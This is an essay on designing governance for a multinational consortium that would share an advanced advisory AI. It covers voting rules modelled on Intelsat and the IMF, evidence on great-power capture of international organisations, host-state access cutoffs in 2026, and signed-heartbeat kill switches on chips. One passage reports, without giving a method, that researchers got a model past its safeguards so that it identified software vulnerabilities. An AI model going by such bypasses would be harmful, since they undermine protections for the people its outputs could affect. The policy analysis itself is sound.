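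The draft has another gap. Enforcement also counts as a major decision, so the other members could not vote to enforce the treaty against the United States without American votes. MacAskill relies partly on physical safeguards, such as kill switches and model weights divided among the founders. The charter could also bar a member from voting on its own breach. Only the other members' 48 points would then count, and a two-thirds majority would need 32 of them. To close the gap over company shares, the charter could fix each state's votes separately and let investors buy non-voting claims on profits.

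### Making the largest member find partners

Intelsat's first voting rule would have worked whatever share of the votes the United States held. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) gave the United States 61.0% of the votes at the start. Newcomers could take no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share would stay above about 50.6%, enough to decide ordinary matters alone.

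But fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, prices and large contracts, needed the votes of the largest member, the United States, plus another 12.5 percentage points. If the committee did not agree within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 points between them, so the European members could delay a satellite launch but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States.

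This kind of rule would fix the problem with the 23% in MacAskill's draft. A United States with 67.5% of the votes would meet a two-thirds threshold alone, but under Intelsat's rule it would still need 12.5 of the remaining 32.5 points. It would keep its veto and only have to persuade a few allies, so the risk of deadlock would be modest. However, the United States would have reason to court the three allies who could supply the last 8.5 points, and it could offer them favours it denied to the rest.

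The permanent agreement of 1971, which took effect in 1973, went further. Its voting article, which the Japanese space agency JAXA publishes, barred any governor on the board from casting more than 40% of the votes. The other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision could pass in either of two ways:

- at least four governors voted for it, with two-thirds of the votes between them
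- all but three of the governors voted for it, whatever their share of the votes

A member at the 40% cap could block a decision by the first route but not by the second. On a board of 20, any 17 governors could overrule it. This is a useful compromise for an AI consortium, because the strongest member could block a decision backed by a narrow coalition of rivals, but not one backed by nearly everyone. In MacAskill's draft, a 40% cap would also require the United States to win more than ten percentage points of the vote from other members, even for ordinary decisions.

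Intelsat's agreement also specified who decided which voting rule applied. Procedural questions needed only a simple majority of governors, with one vote each. The chairman ruled on whether a question was procedural, and two-thirds of the governors present, again with one vote each, could overturn the ruling. MacAskill's draft lists major decisions but has no similar procedure for disputes about which decisions count as major. If members settled those disputes by ordinary vote, the United States could reclassify a major decision as a minor one.

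Intelsat's members made most of their early decisions unanimously, according to Forethought's history. The voting formulas may still have mattered, since members who know how a vote would go often settle before it. But the unanimity suggests that a dominant member may rarely need to use its majority as long as the others want the same thing. Intelsat's members could agree more easily about telephone calls than the members sharing a question-answerer would about military advice.

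### High thresholds and shares that hardly move

The IMF makes most day-to-day decisions by a simple majority, but major policy decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.49%, so it can block a major decision on its own, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

Petróczy calculated the Banzhaf index of all 191 IMF members at different thresholds. With a 50% threshold, the United States scores 23.26%, well above its share of the votes, while Japan, China and Germany score slightly below their shares. With an 85% threshold, all four score 2.91%, because most coalitions that reach 85% only just reach it, and losing even Germany's 5.31% of the votes would defeat nearly all of them.

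Despite the fall from 23.26% to 2.91%, the United States is still the only member that can block a decision alone under the higher threshold. It loses the ability to get decisions passed, but a member that likes the existing arrangements may not mind. In an advisory AI consortium, that could be the member that already had most of the compute.

A lower supermajority would bring members' power closer to their share of the votes. At 58%, the United States would have a power score of 16.94%, almost the same as its vote share, though only 26% of possible coalitions could pass a decision. These figures are for the IMF's membership, and a consortium of nine would need its own calculation, but Petróczy's practical advice still applies. Voting weights usually depend on economic facts or hard-won agreements, whereas negotiators can choose a threshold freely, so they should calculate its effects before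 settling on a round fraction.

High thresholds also make it hard to correct the shares. IMF members agreed on a redistribution in 2010, but it took effect only in 2016, largely because the US government and Congress struggled for five years to agree on it, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* cites reports that applying the 2010 formula again would raise China's share by over seven percentage points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5. That would leave the United States with about 14%, too little for a veto, so it has a strong reason to oppose the change.

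The World Bank has a similar problem. When it issues new shares, existing shareholders have a right to keep their percentage of the total. Vestergaard and Wade found that this right lets any shareholder veto a reduction in its relative voting power, and that repeated attempts at reform have stalled.

A five-year wait would be much worse for an AI consortium. A state's share of the world's compute could double in that time, or a new member could bring chips that the project depended on. The drafters could write a formula that recalculates voting shares every year without a vote, and a cap that no recalculation can exceed. Members would have to agree on the formula before they knew whom it would favour. That is hard, but probably easier than persuading a veto holder to give up its veto later.

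### Counting states and money separately

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, began inside the World Bank and used the bank's weighted votes. Developing countries objected, and the members replaced this system in 1994 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 15–19 December 2025*, 2025). To pass a formal vote in the GEF's council, a decision now needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of countries that give 60% of the contributions, so neither donors nor developing countries can pass it on their own.

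The council's seats reflect the same bargain. Under the Global Environment Facility's *Rules of Procedure* (2024), developing countries have 16 of the 32 seats, developed countries 14, and central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union two. According to the GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)*, the council in practice works by consensus, meaning no member objects. The double majority matters mostly as the fallback if consensus fails.

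The IMF requires a double majority to amend its charter. Three-fifths of the members, holding 85% of the votes, must accept an amendment, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. The three-fifths requirement protects small states from amendments that only rich states want, but the 85% threshold still lets the United States veto any amendment.

For an advisory AI, a double majority would be a good defence against domination by the largest contributor. Its weakness is that a powerful member could easily gain votes in the count of states by sponsoring several friendly newcomers. MacAskill's closed list of nine founders avoids this, but it excludes later members from that count. A charter could let newcomers into the count after a waiting period, or require a double majority to admit them.

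Deadlock is also more harmful than at the GEF. When the GEF's council rejects a grant, a forest project is delayed, but if a consortium can't agree on whether to answer a question about an epidemic, people may die before the next meeting. A double majority therefore suits decisions about the rules better than decisions about individual questions.

### Two vetoes and what happens when a vote fails

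Some plans give votes only to the strongest states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that would ban the most powerful training runs. Its Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new action by the council, and either could veto decisions by the coalition's technical staff. Other states could join debates by invitation but could not vote.

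The two council members would each score 50% on the Banzhaf index, and every other state would score zero. The two could together dominate all other states, though neither could dominate the other. If every member must agree, one in four combinations of votes passes a proposal on a two-member council, compared with one in 32 on a five-member council. Scher and colleagues would let the council grow but want to keep it small so that it can act quickly.

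They defend the arrangement as a reflection of existing power. Given their goal, deadlock is fairly safe, because the old limits on training stay in force if the council can't agree to change them. Deadlock is more dangerous when AI methods improve and the old limits become too loose. The director-general could therefore change some limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the council approved it. Because the council appoints the director-general, he or she would owe the job to both governments, and presumably both would have to agree on a dismissal.

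An advisory AI would need a different default, because the members want to use it. If the AI kept answering under the old rules whenever a vote failed, a member that benefited from those rules could keep them by blocking every change. If it stopped until the members agreed, the strongest member could cut off the others' access by withholding its vote, and might have a private system to use instead.

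The drafters could reduce both risks by treating a pause differently from a permanent change. A few members might be able to stop a dangerous line of questions immediately, but for no more than thirty days, and extending the pause would need a double majority. The drafters would also need to stop members from renewing the same pause every month. The charter could carry the previous year's budget forward automatically, so that no member could shut the machine down by refusing to vote on a new one.

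## How powerful states have captured international organizations

A cap on votes or a double majority restrains a strong member only if votes decide what the organisation does. A strong member can also pay others to vote its way, pressure the staff before a proposal reaches a vote, or remove an official who resists. Governments seldom admit to any of this, so researchers look for evidence in flows of money. The best evidence comes from the UN Security Council.

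### The value of a temporary seat

Five of the UN Security Council's fifteen members are permanent and hold vetoes, and the other ten serve two-year terms. A resolution needs nine votes, so even when the five permanent members all agree, they need votes from four of the other ten. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, asked whether developing countries receive more aid while they hold the temporary seats.

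The rotating seats come close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort cases into groups almost at random. Regional groups nominate candidates and the General Assembly elects them by a two-thirds vote, so the choice of members isn't random. But each elected member has to leave on a fixed date, because none can serve two terms in a row. Countries also start campaigning years in advance and can't know whether there will be a crisis during their term. Cameroon and Angola, for example, happened to be on the council when the United States wanted support for invading Iraq in 2003.

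Kuziemko and Werker compared each country's aid during its time on the UN Security Council with the same country's aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. Their American data cover 1946 to 2001. On average, countries received 59% more US aid while they held a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical country. Members' US aid rose by nearly 170% in the third of years when the *New York Times* mentioned the council most, but did not rise in the third when it mentioned the council least. The extra aid started in the year a country was elected and almost disappeared once it left. A country that had only become better at publicising its needs would probably have kept some of it.

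Aid from the UN's own agencies rose by 53% in the busiest years. Of the five agencies that Kuziemko and Werker examined, only UNICEF showed a clear increase, and every head of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. However, donors earmark some UNICEF money for particular projects, so the United States may have been directing only its own contributions.

The percentages are less certain than the pattern. Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and entered zero aid as one dollar, which makes a small grant to a country that had received nothing look like an enormous increase. When they left out the years in which a country received no aid, the rise in US aid in busy years fell from nearly 170% to about 40%. They also couldn't show that the aid changed any votes, because nobody knows how a country would have voted without it.

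Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2008) looked for the same effect at the IMF in *Global Horse Trading*, using data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Temporary council members were under IMF programmes 34% of the time, compared with 28% for other countries. Within the same country, the gap between years on and off the council was 4.2 percentage points. Members also seemed to get fewer conditions, but their loans were no larger than other borrowers'. The main weakness is that a full set of economic controls was available for only about 1,200 of the 7,146 observations, although the effect also held in larger samples with fewer controls. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2009) studied the World Bank in *Development aid and international politics*, using data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. They found that council members received more projects but not larger loans. Both studies tracked which countries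 sat on the council but not how they voted.

Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, added the votes. They collected 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 council decisions between 1946 and 2015. In years when a temporary member sided with the United States on every vote, it received about 42% more US aid, 51% more from the IMF and 51% more from the World Bank. Members that broke with Washington even once had no significant gain. The difference between loyal and disloyal members was statistically clear for US aid and the IMF, but not for the World Bank. (The IMF figure counts years without a loan as zero, so it combines more frequent loans with larger ones and need not contradict the earlier result on loan size.)

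Adding votes made the comparison more relevant but less like an experiment, because governments choose how to vote, while chance plays a large part in when a country serves during a crisis. A new government that wanted better relations with the United States might vote with it and also attract more money for reasons unrelated to its votes. Dreher and colleagues adjusted for each country's voting in the General Assembly but acknowledge that other causes could remain.

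They also found that the United States tended to reward its friends with direct aid and less friendly countries through the IMF and World Bank, where American voters and opposition politicians were less likely to notice. For example, when Ecuador joined the council in 1991, its president was critical of the United States. Washington cut its direct aid to Ecuador, but the World Bank's commitments rose from $45 million in 1989 to $213 million in 1990 and were still $173 million in 1991. A strong member of an AI consortium might likewise use the consortium to give an unfriendly government favours that the member's own legislature would refuse.

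### Influence without a majority

The United States has far less than half the votes at the IMF and the World Bank, and both approve loans by simple majority, so its formal votes can't explain these results. Dreher and colleagues point to the way the boards work. The boards usually decide by consensus on proposals written by management, which tries to avoid proposals that Washington would oppose. Both organizations also have their headquarters in Washington, where American officials can easily join important discussions.

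A powerful state may influence an international organization without asking for favours. Clark and Dolan (2021), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found that when the World Bank lent to countries that voted with the United States at the UN, it demanded fewer policy reforms in return, and on less sensitive subjects. They found no evidence that borrowers had traded favours for American intervention, and suggest that the bank's staff design programmes to suit American preferences on their own initiative. Their evidence is a correlation, and countries that vote with the United States may also have policies that the bank already likes. But if they are right, a charter that banned members from instructing the staff would leave much of this influence in place.

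American influence also varies with American politics. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, re-examined four earlier studies and found that their evidence of US influence came from years of divided government, when the president's party did not control all of Congress. Their explanation is that a president with less control over direct aid turns to the bank instead. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *World Bank Independence*, examined lending to 110 countries and also found differences between administrations. An AI consortium could therefore work well for years and then change quickly after an election in its strongest member.

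Weaker states sometimes gain from informal bargaining too. In a study of World Bank reforms from 1944 to 2018, Carnegie and Clark (2020) found that the bank tended to reward its main shareholders' allies in normal times, but made concessions to other countries when it was performing badly and feared unrest or departures. Small members of an AI consortium would have this leverage only if the consortium needed them.

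### When strong members follow the rules

In *Informal governance in international organizations*, the political scientist Randall Stone (2013) proposes a theory of why powerful states usually obey formal rules but ignore them on important matters. He distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of the rights that a charter grants, such as votes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the organization. Structural power comes from having a good alternative to the organization, especially one that would hurt the other members if the state used it.

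In ordinary times, decisions follow the formal rules, which give weak members more say than their strength alone would. When a strong member cares intensely about something, it takes control for a while and the others tolerate it. Stone argues that a state with a good alternative to membership can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would seriously harm it, so the others accept some exceptions to keep it in the organisation. These exceptions are rare because they bring bad publicity. If they become too common, membership stops being worthwhile for everyone else.

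Under this theory, a strong member breaks a rule when the gain outweighs the bad publicity and lost trust. At a lending body, few decisions are worth a scandal to a great power. At a consortium with a superintelligent adviser, one answer could reveal how to disable a rival's satellites, and the member would still have the answer after the scandal had passed. The rules might work well for most questions, which would probably be about subjects such as crop diseases and bridge designs. They would be most likely to fail on military and strategic questions, which are the main reason for sharing control.

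The limit on abuse would also be weaker. Countries unhappy with the IMF can sometimes borrow elsewhere, but a small state that left the consortium might have no comparable adviser. It could rationally stay even if the strongest member often broke the rules. The strongest member might run a private copy, which would give it a great deal of structural power.

Stone's theory suggests some defences. Courts resist informal pressure better than executives do, because judges must justify their decisions with legal reasons and parties aren't supposed to lobby them. The strongest member would therefore find it harder to influence a tribunal that had to give reasons than a director-general who could approve questions at discretion, though a tribunal could be too slow in an emergency. Stone also expects more informal rule where one state is much stronger than the rest, so a partnership of middle powers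 would be more likely to follow its charter than a consortium that included the United States.

Informal practices can serve purposes other than domination. In the journal issue that Stone's article introduces, Kleine argues that governments in the European Union depart from formal voting rules to help members that face serious political trouble at home. On this view, a consortium that never bent its rules might lose members it could easily have kept.

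### Vetoes in the Security Council

The permanent members of the Security Council can block action against themselves without breaking any rule. Dreher and colleagues counted 230 vetoed drafts between 1946 and 2015, about 9% of the decisions in their data. The count understates the veto's effect, because sponsors often drop drafts they expect to fail.

As a partial safeguard, the UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. But the rule does not cover enforcement, and members have mostly ignored it. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply with a judgment Nicaragua had won against it at the International Court of Justice. In February 2022 Russia vetoed a resolution deploring its own invasion of Ukraine. A consortium that barred members from voting on their own breaches would have to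 extend the bar to votes on enforcement and have someone other than the accused member decide when the bar applied.

Buying votes doesn't always work either. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States put great pressure on temporary members of the UN Security Council and reportedly promised them large rewards. It still could not get enough support, and it never put the resolution authorising force to a vote. The United States invaded anyway, because it could use its army without the council's permission. Members of an AI consortium could similarly outvote the strongest member and find that it had already put the question to its own system.

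### The removal of the OPCW's director-general

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gives each member one vote, so the United States has no more formal voting power than Malta. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first director-general in 1997 and was re-elected unanimously in 2000. He tried to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors while the Bush administration was making its case against Saddam Hussein. The administration accused Bustani of mismanagement and demanded that he leave. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the treaty.

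In March 2002, a motion of no confidence in José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), failed in its executive council. The United States, which paid 22% of the budget, then called a special session of all the members. In April they dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and abstentions did not count. The 48 states cast 87% of the votes but made up only about a third of the membership.

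In 2003 an international labour tribunal ruled Bustani's dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation. This fits Stone's view that courts are harder to influence, but the ruling came more than a year after the dismissal, when a new director-general was already in office. An AI consortium could require the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss its head, and keep the head in office until a tribunal had ruled, with a deadline of perhaps thirty days for the ruling. These rules would also protect a corrupt or reckless director for a month, so the charter might let members suspend the director's access to the system during that time.

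### American spying through the UNSCOM inspections

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) began searching Iraq for banned weapons in 1991. It had no intelligence service of its own, so governments lent it experts, surveillance flights and listening equipment. This made the inspections much more effective, and UNSCOM destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons. From 1996 it also intercepted Iraqi communications to learn what Iraq was hiding.

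In early 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams in Iraq. The *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, without telling UNSCOM, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UN weapons inspections did not resume until November 2002. By then a new commission had replaced UNSCOM, and its inspectors were paid by the UN instead of by their own governments.

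The United States did all of this without putting it to a vote of the other members. An AI consortium would face a similar risk if it relied on its strongest member for engineers, servers or security software. That member could secretly copy the question log and learn, even without the answers, which epidemic a health ministry feared, which bank was close to failing, or which border a general staff thought it could not defend.

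### What has protected other organisations

Some international organisations have kept considerable independence. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Ranjit Lall compared 53 international organisations using five governments' ratings of their performance and a survey of their officials. Lall argues that governments pursuing narrow national interests do more damage than officials pursuing their own interests. Organisations should therefore perform better when they are independent in practice, which formal independence does little to guarantee.

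Two UN food agencies illustrate the difference. The World Food Programme and the Food and Agriculture Organization have nearly identical memberships, similar governing bodies and about 4,000 full-time staff each. But among 50 organisations that Britain and Australia rated, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the Food and Agriculture Organization fifth from the bottom. Consistent with Lall's account, Kuziemko and Werker found no significant rise in World Food Programme aid to Security Council members, even in busy years, although their estimate for this agency is imprecise.

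Lall (2023), in *Making International Institutions Work*, identifies two things that protect international organisations from capture by governments. Some organisations work closely with charities, companies, local authorities or other international bodies, which then defend them against governments. Others do work that is hard for governments to monitor, so their officials know more about it than the states that might interfere. The book's health chapter contrasts the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund, which gained independence over time, with the World Health Organization and UNAIDS, which lost it.

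This evidence is limited because rich donor governments produced the ratings, and they may favour organisations that already do what they want. Good performance could also earn an organisation more freedom, so the effect may run in both directions.

For an advisory AI, wide use looks like a much safer protection than work that governments can't monitor. If hospitals, universities and relief agencies in many countries relied on the system every day, a government that tried to take it over would face complaints from its own citizens. Unmonitored work would also make interference harder, but it would give a few officials unsupervised access to a superintelligent adviser, and they could capture the consortium themselves.

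Reform from within has also worked at times. Morrison, writing in the same issue as Stone, found that the World Bank showed less favouritism towards developing countries on its executive board after institutional reforms. He credits those reforms to skilful informal pressure by the United States and other leading donors, so the kind of influence that usually bends rules helped to enforce them in this case.

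### Signs that a member is taking control

Members should watch who appoints the staff, above all those who see the questions, maintain the logs or can copy the weights. Who pays them also matters, as UNSCOM's borrowed experts showed. Nationality alone is a poor guide, since the World Food Programme does well in Lall's comparison even though Americans have led it since 1992. A better warning sign would be a run of early dismissals or unrenewed contracts among officials who had refused one member's requests.

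A member can gain more control than its votes give it by earmarking its contributions. Suppose a state provides 20% of the consortium's general budget but 80% of the compute that donors have reserved for particular projects. It might have only a fifth of the votes and still determine much of what the system works on. The consortium could publish both percentages for each member every year, along with the conditions attached to each gift.

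Decisions made off the agenda leave fewer records, but members could look for gaps in the record by counting the decisions that took effect before the board discussed them and the proposals that were dropped after private talks with one government. They can infer little from a long run of unanimous votes, because members may really agree or management may never propose anything the strongest member dislikes.

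Exceptions to the rules are probably the most useful sign of capture. In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone expected American influence at the IMF to appear as exceptions for countries that mattered to the United States and urgently needed money. A consortium could record every request to skip a queue, ask a forbidden question or keep an answer secret, then compare the strongest member's success rate with that of the others. For example, the strongest member might win 36 of its 40 requests in a year (90%), while the others win 48 of their 160 (30%).

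The strongest member might have made better requests, so auditors would need a fairer comparison. They could use Kuziemko and Werker's method and check whether the gap widened during international crises, when favours were worth more. They could also submit identical questions under different members' names and see whether the staff treated them differently. That test could reveal whether staff favour powerful members without being asked, as Clark and Dolan suspect happens at the World Bank. An investigator looking for improper phone calls there might find none.

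## Deciding where the system runs and who can cut off access

The state that hosts the machines can cut off the other members of a consortium without a vote. It can order the company that runs the system to stop serving foreigners, and the company will usually obey because its offices, bank accounts and staff are within that state's reach. In June 2026 the US government gave such an order for two of Anthropic's models, and it stayed in force for 18 days.

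### The American restrictions of 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to powerful AI models. Developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom developers and officials would choose together. The section on the framework expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing.

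A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government directed the company on 12 June to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The government cited national security but did not explain its specific concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

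A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department used export controls, which governments usually apply to goods such as weapons parts and advanced chips. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known American use of such controls on a particular frontier model. Under these rules, letting a foreigner in the United States use controlled technology can count as a "deemed export", so a German engineer in California could lose access just as a customer in Berlin would.

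Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found they could do the same, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

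The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". French President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that the models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. Diplomats and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also discussed access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The leaders agreed to share data and develop common standards for assessing AI (Bitter, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping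 the Digital Future of the G7*, 2026), but neither the talks nor the agreement gave an ally the right to use an American model.

US organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). These were more than 100 US companies and institutions (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to check their systems for weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

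In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Allied governments were not parties to the agreement, although their citizens had lost access.

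### How voluntary the voluntary framework was

OpenAI restricted a new model without receiving an export order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put this first group at around 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. The company objected to this process becoming the long-term default, and scheduled the wider release for 9 July.

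On 17 July the television network CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House was now deciding who could use new models from both companies (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, and Quartz, 2026). According to the report, the companies would need approval for their partners through a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that "Decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

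The official documents support part of the White House's account. The White House (2026) announcement of Gold Eagle describes a clearinghouse where government and industry collect reports of software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it doesn't mention approving customers. But Altman's memo is good evidence that officials approved customers for at least one release. The order's disclaimer about licensing applied only to its own section, so it didn't limit the export controls the Commerce Department used ten days later. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

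In August the leading companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review (Fortune, 2026). The administration did not plan to publish it, including its thresholds for covered models and its list of trusted partners. It was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). A state deciding whether to join a consortium hosted in the United States would want those rules in the charter, where the host could not change them alone.

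A consortium could also make it easier for the host to cut off only foreigners. The June order hurt the United States because Anthropic had to cut off Americans too. If a consortium recorded every questioner's nationality, perhaps to share out computing time fairly, the host could use those records to exclude foreigners and keep its own service running. The charter could have the other founders hold the records, so that the machines would receive only a valid permit to ask a question.

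### The host's security case

American officials feared, with good reason, that Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies might misuse models such as Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The director of the CIA compared the most advanced models of this kind to nuclear weapons. A single government can stop a dangerous service within hours, while a nine-member board might need longer than that just to meet. The host government also has police and counter-intelligence services to protect the site.

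Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It argues that the June order did not meet these conditions, and that applying the order's standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic is an interested party, but its finding that weaker models could reproduce the reported results is hard to reconcile with a worldwide shutdown.

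There is a much stronger case for letting the host stop the system in an emergency than for letting it choose who regains access afterward. A way around the safeguards is as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one in Moscow, but export controls mainly restrict foreigners. A charter could therefore let the host order a short emergency pause on its own, as long as the pause applied to every member, including the host.

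### SWIFT and the International Criminal Court

SWIFT, a bank-owned cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages that banks use to arrange international payments. It used to store copies of these messages in both the Netherlands and the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get large numbers of them from the American data centre and search them for terrorist financing. Most of SWIFT's customers learned of the searches only when newspapers revealed them in 2006. The Treasury didn't need a vote of the cooperative's members to get the data, because it was stored on American soil.

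SWIFT then opened a data centre in Switzerland and, from 2010, stopped storing intra-European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to obtain them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one in July, under which the EU police agency Europol checks each American request. The move gave Europe bargaining power, though the Treasury still got data. An advisory AI's question log would be at least as tempting a target as payment messages, and keeping it outside the strongest member's territory would offer similar protection.

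Location gave SWIFT less protection against sanctions. In 2012 the EU ordered SWIFT, which is based in Belgium, to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks, while the US Congress was considering penalties against SWIFT itself. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and threatened SWIFT with sanctions if it kept serving certain Iranian banks. SWIFT suspended several of those banks, although the EU still supported the agreement. The banks that owned SWIFT needed access to dollars and the American financial system.

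The International Criminal Court is in The Hague, and the United States is not a member. In February 2025 the Trump administration sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected but said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

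A court can change its email provider in a few months, but a consortium that depended on one American company for its advisory AI's software, repairs and engineers might find no comparable replacement. Moving the machines abroad but keeping a single American operator would solve only the first of the problems SWIFT faced.

### Data centres in several countries

MacAskill's draft for Forethought would put half the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries. The American half is partly a concession to win Washington's agreement, and electricity is also generally cheaper in the United States. The treaty text needs tightening, because it puts the second half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so read literally, the text would allow all the data centres to be there.

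Splitting the sites would stop a host from shutting down the whole service by closing its own buildings. If each half could answer 500 difficult questions a day and the United States seized its half, the other members would still have 500. But the United States would have the other half, and could add some of the far larger computing capacity that its companies own. The other founders would also become hosts, and any of them could seize the machines on its territory.

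The sites abroad would help only if the other members could run them without American permission. The June order applied to foreign users everywhere, so an American company with servers in Germany would have had to turn away Germans. American export rules could also block replacement chips. The consortium would need its own engineers at each site, a stock of spare parts, and probably a second contractor from another country. It would have to pay for these precautions every year, even if nothing went wrong.

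Separate sites would also slow development. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so distance makes training harder and requires very fast connections. Each site needs guards, staff with security clearances and protection from hackers, and a weakness at any one site could be enough for a thief to succeed.

A legal promise from the host country is easier to arrange but weaker. The United States promised in a 1947 agreement not to obstruct travel to the UN's headquarters in New York, yet it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva, but a consortium could not move a data centre so easily.

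### A kill switch for every founder

MacAskill also wants the leaders of every founding country to have access to kill switches for the data centres. He mainly worries that the United States might take full control of the data centres after they had produced AGI. If the switches worked, the other founding countries could then shut down the chips.

An off switch would be harder to defeat if the chips needed a signal to keep running, because soldiers in the building could block a stop signal by cutting the cable. Each chip would check every few hours for a fresh digital signature from the founders and stop if none arrived. The host could not forge the signature without the founders' secret keys, and blocking it would stop the chips. The host might still alter the chips to skip the check, but that would take time, perhaps days or months, during which the other members could respond. The chips'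 designer, today probably an American company, would also have to be trustworthy.

A kill switch cannot restore anyone's access. If the United States stopped serving Japan, Japan could use its switch to stop the machines for everyone, but it still couldn't ask a question. Threatening a shutdown would protect Japan's access only if the United States valued the shared system and had no copy elsewhere, since stopping the chips does not erase copied weights.

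Nine separate switches would also let each of nine governments interrupt medical research during an unrelated quarrel. Suppose each founder has a 3% chance per year of misusing its switch or losing the key to a hacker, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure would be 1 − 0.97^9, or about 24% a year. If a shutdown needed any three founders, the chance of at least three failures in the same year would be about 0.2%. Allies tend to act together, so the real risk would be higher, but a threshold of three would still be much safer than nine separate switches. However, an excluded member would need two others to help it shut the system down.

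### Dividing the weights

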